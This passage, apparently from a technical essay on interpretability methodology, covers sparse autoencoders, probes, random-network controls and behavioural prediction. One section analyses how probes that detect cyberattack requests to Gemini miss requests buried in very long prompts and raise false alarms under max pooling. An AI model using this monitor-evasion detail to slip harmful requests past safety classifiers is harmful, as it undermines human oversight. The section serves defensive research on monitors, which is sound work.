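For GPT-2, w is 0.97 and the SAE leaves 0.4% of the total variance unexplained, so it misses about 13% of the variance not included in w. For Qwen-2.5-7B, an SAE that explained 99.96% of the total variance missed 33% of the variance outside w.

The same direction affected which latents looked important. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no match in an SAE trained with another seed, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

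Leaving out the first position solves the problem only in some models. It reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share was still 99.7%. Delisle and Tan instead remove the direction from the activations before training the SAE and add it back to the SAE's output. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 latents that recurred with another seed from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

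Special tokens can also distort comparisons between SAEs. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired latents from different models and measured how similarly they were arranged. Pairs that fired mainly on padding, end-of-text markers, spaces or punctuation greatly lowered the scores, so the researchers removed them. This is reasonable, but the high similarity they report applies only to the remaining latents.

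### Early and late moves in Othello-GPT

The best-known probes that leave out certain positions come from work on Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from the moves so far. To find out whether the model keeps track of the board, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. They describe splitting the activations randomly into training and validation sets and don't mention leaving out any moves.

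In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda dropped the first five and last five moves of each game, leaving about 50, because the model seemed to behave strangely at both ends. For example, the activation on the first move was about 20 times as large as on any other. A linear probe's score grows in proportion to the activation, so a wrong prediction on that move could produce a very large training loss and pull the probe's weights towards fitting that one position.

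The mix of labels also changes during a game. After five moves, 55 of the 64 squares are empty, so a probe that always predicts "empty" is right 86% of the time. After 55 moves, only five squares are empty and the same probe is right 8% of the time.

Nanda also scored the probes only on the middle moves and notes that this made the task somewhat easier than the original. The linear probes of Li and colleagues had an error rate of at least 20%, while Nanda's were almost perfect. Nanda attributes the difference to the model representing pieces as "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white.

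The missing moves cannot explain the whole improvement. Ten moves out of 60 are about 17% of the data, so the earlier probes must also have made mistakes in the middle of the game, even if they were wrong about every square on those ten moves. But Nanda's accuracy figures cover only the middle of the game.

### SAEs on texts longer than their training data

An SAE can also fail on texts longer than those used to train it. Researchers tested a public set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, trained on 128-token sequences of web text, on 1,024-token sequences from the same corpus. The SAEs worked normally up to about 128 tokens. Beyond that, the reconstruction error and the number of active latents rose sharply, and the model became worse at predicting the next token when the researchers replaced its activations with an SAE's reconstructions.

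The early layers were affected most. The SAE for the activations entering the first layer worked only up to its training length, while the one for the last layer worked up to about 200 tokens. Part of the reason may be that GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's own vector, and the SAEs weren't trained on the vectors for later positions. These vectors should matter most at the start of the model, because activations in later layers are about ten times larger. They probably don't explain the errors in later layers. Many newer models, including Llama and Gemma, encode position inside the attention layers instead, so SAEs trained on them may not fail in the same way.

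Early-layer SAEs also looked better than late-layer ones on short test passages but worse on longer ones. On the Lambada benchmark, in which the model completes a fairly short passage, replacing early-layer activations did little harm and replacing late-layer activations did much more. On questions from children's books, each with 20 sentences of context, GPT-2 small had an accuracy of 41.9%. Replacing early-layer activations reduced this to about 0%, while replacing later-layer activations preserved about two thirds of it.

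### How pooling depends on length

A pooling method that works on short texts can fail on long ones. Suppose ordinary tokens have an average score of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a harmful request consists of 20 tokens with an average score of 5. The average score of a text containing the request is 1 if the text has 100 tokens, but about 0.0001 if it has 900,000.

Lowering the threshold for longer texts would not be enough, because the request's contribution to the average shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of tokens, while random variation in the average shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. The table shows how far the request raises the average, in standard deviations of that average. It also shows how often a harmless text causes a false alarm if the probe instead uses the highest token score and one ordinary token in a million exceeds the threshold.

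| Tokens in text | Request's share of text | Effect on the mean | False alarms with the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 10 standard deviations | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 3.2 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 1 | 1% |
| 900,000 | 0.002% | 0.1 | 59% |

The last column is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ, which assumes that false alarms on different tokens are independent, though in real text they tend to cluster. If they came in groups of ten at the same overall rate, about 9% of the longest texts would contain a false alarm.

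Taking the maximum prevents the rest of the text from diluting the request, but every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. For only 0.1% of 900,000-token texts to set off a false alarm, the rate per token would have to be about one in 900 million. An analyst would need about 2.7 billion harmless tokens without a false alarm to be confident of such a rate, according to the 3/n rule that Eypasch and colleagues give for surgical complications.

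In this idealised example, a threshold of 6 would achieve that rate and still catch 97% of the requests. But an analyst with only short texts would have little reason to set it so high, and real scores may have more extreme values than a bell curve.

An attention probe uses a weighted average, with larger weights for tokens that look relevant. This helps less as the text gets longer. If each token of the request gets 150 times the weight of an ordinary token, the request receives 97% of the total weight in a text of 100 tokens but only 0.3% in a text of 900,000.

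A compromise is to average the scores within a short sliding window and take the highest average. With a ten-token window, the standard deviation for ordinary text falls from 1 to about 0.32, while a window inside the request still averages 5. A threshold of 2.5 is then about eight standard deviations from both means. Neighbouring tokens often have similar scores, so the benefit would be smaller in practice.

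The right method also depends on what the analyst is looking for. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes SAEs trained on activations averaged over whole conversation turns, which have a mean length of about 170 tokens. Averaging keeps what the tokens have in common and removes details that vary from token to token, so it helps identify the topic of a turn but would hide a brief request within a long turn.

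### Long prompts to Gemini

Kramár and colleagues ran into these problems with probes that detect cyberattack requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and chose the thresholds using other short prompts. Their long test prompts combined short requests with whole code repositories. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful ones, the request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

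| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Attention with rolling windows | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Maximum | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Maximum, 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% |

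The linear and attention probes detected most short attacks but few or almost none of the long ones. This fits the idea that longer text dilutes the signal from an attack. According to one passage in the paper, attention probes trigger too often on long prompts, but in these results the attention probe gave no false alarms and missed nearly nine in ten attacks.

Training on long prompts largely solved the problem, so an attention probe can handle them. But it raised the cost of training 22-fold. The activations did not fit in the processors' memory, even on a large cluster, so the researchers had to build a system to move the data in and out during training.

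The rolling-window probe, which averages over windows of ten tokens with learned weights and takes the highest result, did almost as well without any long training prompts. The percentages for most probes are consistent with a test set of 231 long attacks. If that is the size, this probe missed seven, and its result differed from that of the probe trained on long prompts by only a few prompts. The result also depends on the threshold. When the researchers gave more weight to avoiding false alarms, the rolling-window probe missed 9.96% of the long attacks, while its false alarms on long harmless prompts fell to 0.37%.

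Another probe, designed by an automated search, missed 4.76% of the long attacks. Kramár and colleagues describe it as trained only on short prompts. Its weights were trained that way, but the search used some long prompts to choose between designs.

The probes based on a maximum had the opposite problem. They have several "heads" that each score every token, and they add up each head's highest score. The version with 20 heads wrongly flagged 82.14% of the long harmless prompts, compared with about 1% of the short ones. If tokens caused false alarms independently, a chance of about two in a million per token would be enough to produce this result.

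Adding up several maxima can make the problem worse. If values follow a bell curve, the highest of 1,000 is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 900,000 is about 4.8 above it. Each head's maximum is then about 1.6 standard deviations higher on the longer text, and the sum over 20 heads rises by about 32. A threshold chosen on short prompts is not adjusted for this rise. However, results for probes of this type varied widely between random seeds, so chance may explain part of the difference between the two versions.

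Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a language model that read the text directly, also did worse on long prompts, missing 55.41% of the long attacks compared with 11.37% of the short ones. The test prompts are quite artificial, since each surrounds one short request with code that has little to do with an attack. A real attacker might spread the harmful material over the whole prompt, which would make it easier to detect with an average and perhaps harder to detect with a short window.

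### When truncation is harmless

Cutting texts does little harm if the property being studied depends only on nearby tokens. A neuron that detects the compound word "prime factors" depends on only two words, so pieces of 64 tokens will contain nearly everything relevant. Cuts will split a few examples but are unlikely to change the neuron's description.

Luo and colleagues offer some evidence that many latents are local. In their SAEs, each latent has a running value that combines its new activation with its previous value:

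new value = λ × previous value + (1 − λ) × new activation

The SAE learns a separate λ for each latent. If λ is 0.5, half of the old value is gone after one token. At the maximum allowed λ, 0.999, losing half takes about 693 tokens. For most latents, the learned λ made old values fade quickly, and only a small group retained information for long. The overall pattern changed little across training sequence lengths from 32 to 512 tokens.

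A cut within that range therefore seems to matter little for a study of how quickly latents forget. But the individual latents may have differed even though the overall pattern was similar, and 512 tokens is far shorter than many prompts.

Truncation is also harmless if the claim covers only the lengths studied. A researcher who uses sequences of 64 tokens can describe what makes a latent fire in the first 64 tokens of a text. To extend the claim, the researcher could compute the latent's activation twice on tokens late in long documents, once with all the preceding text and once with only the last 64 tokens of it. The sample should include tokens on which the latent fires only with the full text, since a search through short pieces would miss them.

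## Separating the model's properties from the data's

A pattern that recurs in new samples, other corpora and longer texts could still be a property of the text rather than the model. A model computes its activations from its input, so regularities in language can appear in the activations even if the model does not use them.

### Structure that a model does not use

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a 2025 post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that this is a general weakness of methods that study one layer's activations in isolation, including SAEs. These methods find "features of the activations", which describe the activations compactly. Researchers usually want "features of the model", the quantities that the model's later steps use.

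In the post's simplest example, a model computes a function of two inputs, x and y, which happen to lie on a curve throughout the data. Suppose that y always equals x² and that the model adds the two inputs. Its activations trace out the curve, so an SAE might learn latents for different stretches of it, although the model never uses the relation between x and y. A second model that ignores y and computes x + x² would give the same outputs on the data, and the two models differ only off the curve. When x is 0.5 and y is 0.25, both give 0.75. If y is changed to 1, the first gives 1.5 and the second still gives 0.75.

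Real training data contain far more regularities than a model of limited size can use. The post concludes that fully explaining the activations could be harder than fully explaining what the model does with them.

An SAE can also capture the right information but divide it into latents that don't match the variables the model uses. Suppose a model represents objects that are red or blue and square or circular, and its later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four latents could have one for each colour and one for each shape, with two active at a time, or one for each combination, such as "red square", with one active at a time. If each property adds a vector of length 1 and these vectors are at right angles, the latent activations sum to 2 with separate latents and √2 (about 1.41) with combined ones. The sparsity penalty applies to this sum, so training favours the combined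 latents. These reconstruct the activations perfectly and are easy to describe, but none of them is a variable that the later layers read.

According to the post, however, this does not always happen. If three colours and three shapes were active at once, in every combination, the SAE would need nine active latents to represent the combinations but only six to represent the separate properties.

### Replies to the argument

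One reader of the post replied that a decomposition can be useful even if it differs from the model's own. Suppose a later layer adds 2 to the output for red and 3 for square. The combined latents then contribute 5 for a red square, 2 for a red circle, 3 for a blue square and 0 for a blue circle. An analyst can recover the effect of red by comparing objects of the same shape, but only if the data includes both colours of that shape. If every object is either a red square or a blue circle, the analyst sees only 5 and 0 and cannot divide the 5 between colour and shape.

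The writers answered that the same defence would apply to the model's neurons, which also contain all the information in some form. The reader thought SAEs still had an advantage if people could understand their latents more easily.

Other readers suggested considering how a feature affects the model's output, for example by training SAEs to preserve that output. The writers regard this as a concession, because it uses information from outside a single layer. Using several layers may not be enough either. If a layer only rotates the points on the curve, the curve is present in the activations before and after that layer, so a method trained on both sets would still find it.

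The writers agree that their examples don't prove the approach must fail. The question is hard to settle on real models because nobody has a list of their true features. *Or, partly against discussion about generic “features” in mechanistic interpretability*, another online post, notes that the only features its author would definitely call true units of computation come from toy models trained on algorithmic tasks.

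### Shuffled labels and random networks

Researchers can at least test whether a method would have found the same thing without the model's training. For a probe, the easiest control is to train a second probe on shuffled labels. If it fits those labels as well as the original probe fit the real ones, the original's fit isn't evidence that the model represents the feature, because the method can fit arbitrary labels.

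Shuffling the labels cannot reveal whether a probe relies on a shortcut. If every French text in the data is formal, shuffling breaks the labels' link to formality as well as to French. A probe that has learned formality will therefore outperform a probe trained on shuffled labels just as easily as one that has learned French.

A different control keeps the data and randomises the model. (The random directions in the BERT study kept the trained model and randomised only what the analyst read from it.) Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on three random versions of them:

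- the model before any training
- the model with every weight replaced by random numbers, matching the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept

As a further control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so even two uses of the same word had nothing in common.

They took 100 latents from each SAE, had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model describe them, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. Scores for random models were close to those for trained models, while those for the noise control were near chance. Among the individual latents they show from Pythia-6.9B, four from layers 0 and 4 of the trained model had an average AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.51 for four from the same layers of the noise control. Four from layers 24 and 28 of the trained model averaged 0.71. Training the SAEs on a billion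 tokens instead of 100 million gave similar results.

Random networks can do so well because a random layer still treats a given word consistently. Suppose an activation x is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions change, but the sparse z stays the same, so an SAE can still find it. One latent from a random network fired on the word "small", and another on "Fest" in festival names. Random layers may also add sparsity. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found that the outputs of a small random network were almost as sparse for pure noise as for structured inputs.

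Heap and colleagues did find one difference between the trained and random models, in how widely each latent's activations were spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, whereas in random models most latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Only the trained models had latents that fired on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions well.

Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score is not enough to show that an SAE has found learned computations. They do not conclude that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. A latent for "small" may still be important in a trained model, even though a random network has one too, because the trained model may use it.

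*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, includes a similar comparison between trained and random versions of Pythia-1B. SAEs for the trained model did much better on most tests that use labelled concepts, but only slightly better on description scores. On one test, which removes the latents for a concept and measures the effect on probes, SAEs for the random model scored higher. The tests were meant for comparing SAEs on the same model, so comparisons between models are harder to interpret.

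### Random parts in the autoencoder

A researcher can also keep the trained model and randomise parts of the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, froze either the latents' directions or the weights that compute their activations at random values. In a third version, the directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The headline results were:

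| Test | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Description score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The version with movable directions is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction at right angles to that starting direction, so training can still change it considerably. Even so, differences of 0.03 are too small to show that an SAE has found the model's features.

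Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43% of the features.

These controls also help show what a score means. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports that a random projection with the same number of active latents as a real SAE scored 0.744 on a probing test. That was well below the real SAE's score, but someone who assumed a useless SAE would score 0.5 could easily mistake 0.744 for a modest success. Scrambling the latents' directions made no detectable difference on three of the six tests, because those tests use only the half of the SAE that computes activations.

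### Changing the feature

None of these controls shows whether the model uses a feature. To test this, researchers change the feature in the activations and check whether the output changes. If the output doesn't change on a wide range of inputs, the model probably doesn't depend on the feature.

A change in the output is harder to interpret. In the curve example, moving an activation along the curve from (0.5, 0.25) to (1, 1) raises the adding model's output from 0.75 to 2. An analyst could take this as proof that the model uses position on the curve, when it uses only x and y. Changing x alone would be a better test because it moves the activation off the curve.

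Readers of the Apollo post raised the same difficulty. A feature the model has not learned may influence features it has learned, so changing it will affect the output. Changing a direction that is merely close to a real feature will also have an effect. The best direction for a probe is often not the best one for changing behaviour, so a failed intervention may only mean that the researcher chose the wrong direction.

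### Predicting behaviour where two rules disagree

The two models in the curve example give different outputs once x and y no longer go together. Similarly, when any two cues usually coincide, inputs on which they conflict can show which one a model relies on. *What Shapes Feature Representations?* describes experiments with artificial data in which two features both predicted the label, and the trained models preferentially represented one of them.

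Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tried to predict the outcome of such conflicts from a model's internals. They trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of up to 40 parentheses. Two rules fitted every training string:

- Counting: the string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses.
- Nesting: the numbers are also equal, and reading from the left, closing parentheses never outnumber opening ones.

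The string "(())" satisfies both rules and "(()" satisfies neither. The test strings, such as "())(", satisfy only the counting rule. The models had one to three layers and differed in number of attention heads, regularisation and random seed. All reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind as the training strings.

On the test strings, most models followed either the counting rule or the nesting rule. A smaller group accepted any string that began with an opening parenthesis. These models did not use that shortcut on ordinary strings, or their accuracy there would have been much lower. An analyst could have studied their outputs on any number of ordinary strings without seeing the shortcut.

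Li and colleagues then examined attention heads, the units within an attention layer that assign weights to earlier tokens. Using only ordinary strings, they searched for heads that separated positions where closing parentheses outnumber opening ones from all other positions by giving one group consistently more attention. Models with at least one such head were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the test strings. This held among both two-layer and three-layer models, so depth alone does not explain it.

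They found a similar link in 79 models that turn statements into questions. "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes a question when "does" moves to the front. "Does" is both the first auxiliary verb and the main one, so the training data fit either a rule that moves the first auxiliary or a rule that moves the main one. The rules give different results for "My unicorn that does wait can move the dogs", where "does" is the first auxiliary and "can" is the main one. Models with an attention head that put more than 20% of its attention on the main auxiliary in ordinary sentences tended to move the main auxiliary when the results differed.

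Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want more evidence of this kind. They argue that a scientific theory should make correct predictions about data nobody has seen yet. They point out that most studies of a model's circuits, the groups of components behind a particular behaviour, examine only one model and often only one stage of its training.

### How a pattern can predict a rule without causing it

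To test whether the heads caused the nesting behaviour, Li and colleagues forced every head to spread its attention equally over all earlier tokens. Some models had heads that always attended to positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones, and these models became worse at the nesting rule. More often, the heads switched between attending to those positions and avoiding them, depending on how the string ended, and evening out their attention made these models better at the rule. In the question task, evening out attention made almost no difference.

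A head can therefore predict that a model follows a rule even if it makes the model less accurate at applying that rule. This is possible because the prediction is based on differences between models, while the intervention measures the head's effect within one model. Suppose 50 of 100 models follow the nesting rule and 40 of those have the head, while only 10 of the 50 counting models have it. A model with the head has an 80% chance of following the nesting rule, and a model without it has a 20% chance. Suppose also that removing the head from a nesting model raises its accuracy on the test strings from 85% to 90%. The head is then a good indicator of which rule a model has learned, even though it slightly lowers the accuracy of the nesting models that have it.

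This could happen if the training that produces the nesting rule also produces the head. Li and colleagues suggest that the head may be a side effect of learning the rule, or may work properly on ordinary strings but malfunction on the test strings. They doubt it is left over from early training, because it was more common in models trained with weight decay, a penalty that tends to remove unused parts.

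The intervention's effect depended on the data. Equalising attention lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on the test strings, and the correlation between the two effects was 0.24. A model may have backup mechanisms that work well enough only on ordinary strings. A researcher who tested the heads only on ordinary strings could wrongly conclude that the heads hardly matter.

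Predictions of this kind are hard to make for a single large model. Li and colleagues could compare hundreds of models and knew in advance which rules the models might have learned, but researchers studying a commercial chatbot usually have neither advantage.

### Which texts to use

Researchers disagree about which data distribution claims about a model should be based on. Some argue that it should match the training data, because a narrow set of texts can hide some of a neuron's uses. Ramaswamy and colleagues give similar advice for image probes. However, a sample that matches the training data rarely separates properties that usually occur together.

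Matching the data to deployment makes more sense for a monitor, because its misses and false alarms depend on the inputs it receives. One reader of the Apollo post argued that this applies to safety in general, since the same weights might be safe on one set of problems and unsafe on another. But deployment is hard to match, because users' habits change and attackers choose their own inputs. Reweighting can correct the mix only for kinds of input the analyst already has.

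Constructed contrasts can remove shortcuts that both of these approaches leave in place, but unusual inputs can also change what a model does internally. In the parentheses models, a quarter of the heads that switched their attention according to the string's ending behaved differently on the test strings, consistently attending to the positions they should have avoided. Results from contrasts therefore need checking on ordinary text.

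The remaining option is to study a narrow task and make only narrow claims. A comment on *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, a post announcing a set of SAEs, objects that almost any method will fit a small enough set of data. Take the extreme case of one token repeated in the same context. Every activation in one layer is the same vector x, and every activation in the next is the same vector y. The matrix

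W = y xᵀ / (xᵀx)

turns x into y exactly, so it appears to explain everything between the two layers. It has rank one, meaning that all its outputs lie along a single direction. Given any other activation, it returns a multiple of y, whatever the real model would do.

Using more varied data only partly solves the problem. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so one matrix can fit 2,304 different activations perfectly, provided that none is a weighted sum of the others. The commenter therefore wanted to see SAEs work on the full range of text before trusting their features.

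A reply in the same discussion pointed out that real studies use much more than one token, and that some narrow explanations hold up on inputs designed to break them. It cited a well-known study of how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". According to that study, the model detects the repeated name and avoids it. This suggests that repeating both names should confuse the model, and the researchers found that it did. A matrix fitted to a handful of activations would not have predicted this.

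The commenter also expected a model to use a fairly small set of general algorithms, in which case explanations of different tasks ought to fit together. The person replying thought that even the most capable models might be a huge collection of simple tricks, in which case a separate explanation for each task could be correct. Other researchers would avoid the problem by training a small model on the narrow task and studying that. They could then examine its whole training distribution, but might learn little about larger models.

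### Checking one claim step by step

Suppose an analyst thinks that an SAE latent detects apologies in messages to a customer-support chatbot. All the numbers below are made up.

The analyst first defines P as the English messages that the chatbot receives, and states the claim that at least 80% of the latent's activations are on apologies. In P, 60% of the latent's activations come from short chat messages and 40% from emails.

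The analyst next specifies Q. The analyst has a public collection of chat messages, cut to 64 tokens, and takes 400 activations at random from the latent's whole range. Two people label each message without seeing the latent's description. Q contains no emails or long messages.

The analyst then redraws the sample. Three separate draws of 400 give 91%, 89% and 92%. The standard error is about 1.5 points, so these differences could easily be chance.

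Changing the corpus to emails gives 72%, far below the figure for chat. The average under P is 0.6 × 91% + 0.4 × 72%, or about 83%, so the claim passes. But many of the mistakes are on phrases like "sorry to bother you", which suggests that the latent might respond to the word "sorry". The analyst writes 100 messages of each of four kinds and counts how many activate it:

| | With "sorry" | Without "sorry" |
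|---|---|---|
| Apology | 96 | 38 |
| No apology | 71 | 1 |

On average, including the word "sorry" raises the activation rate by 64 percentage points, and including an apology raises it by 31. "Apologies" was a poor description even though it met the 80% target. The analyst changes it to "the word 'sorry', especially in apologies" and tests the new description on fresh messages.

A random network could easily have a latent for "sorry", as Heap and colleagues found for other words. The 31 points for apologies are more likely to come from training. The analyst can check this by repeating the contrasts with an SAE trained on a randomised copy of the model.

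To test the effect of length, the analyst recomputes 200 activations from late in long email threads, using only the last 64 tokens of text. The latent still fires in 194 cases, so short texts are enough to study most of its activations.

Finally, the analyst removes the latent and measures how often the chatbot acknowledges apologies, with phrases such as "no problem at all". In 300 chat messages, removing the latent lowers the rate from 60% to 35%, while removing other latents of similar strength leaves it at about 59%. In emails, removing the latent lowers the rate only from 58% to 55%.

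The analyst can now say that in English support messages the latent responds mainly to the word "sorry", and does so more often when the writer is apologising. The evidence that the chatbot uses the latent to respond to apologies is good for chat messages but not for emails.
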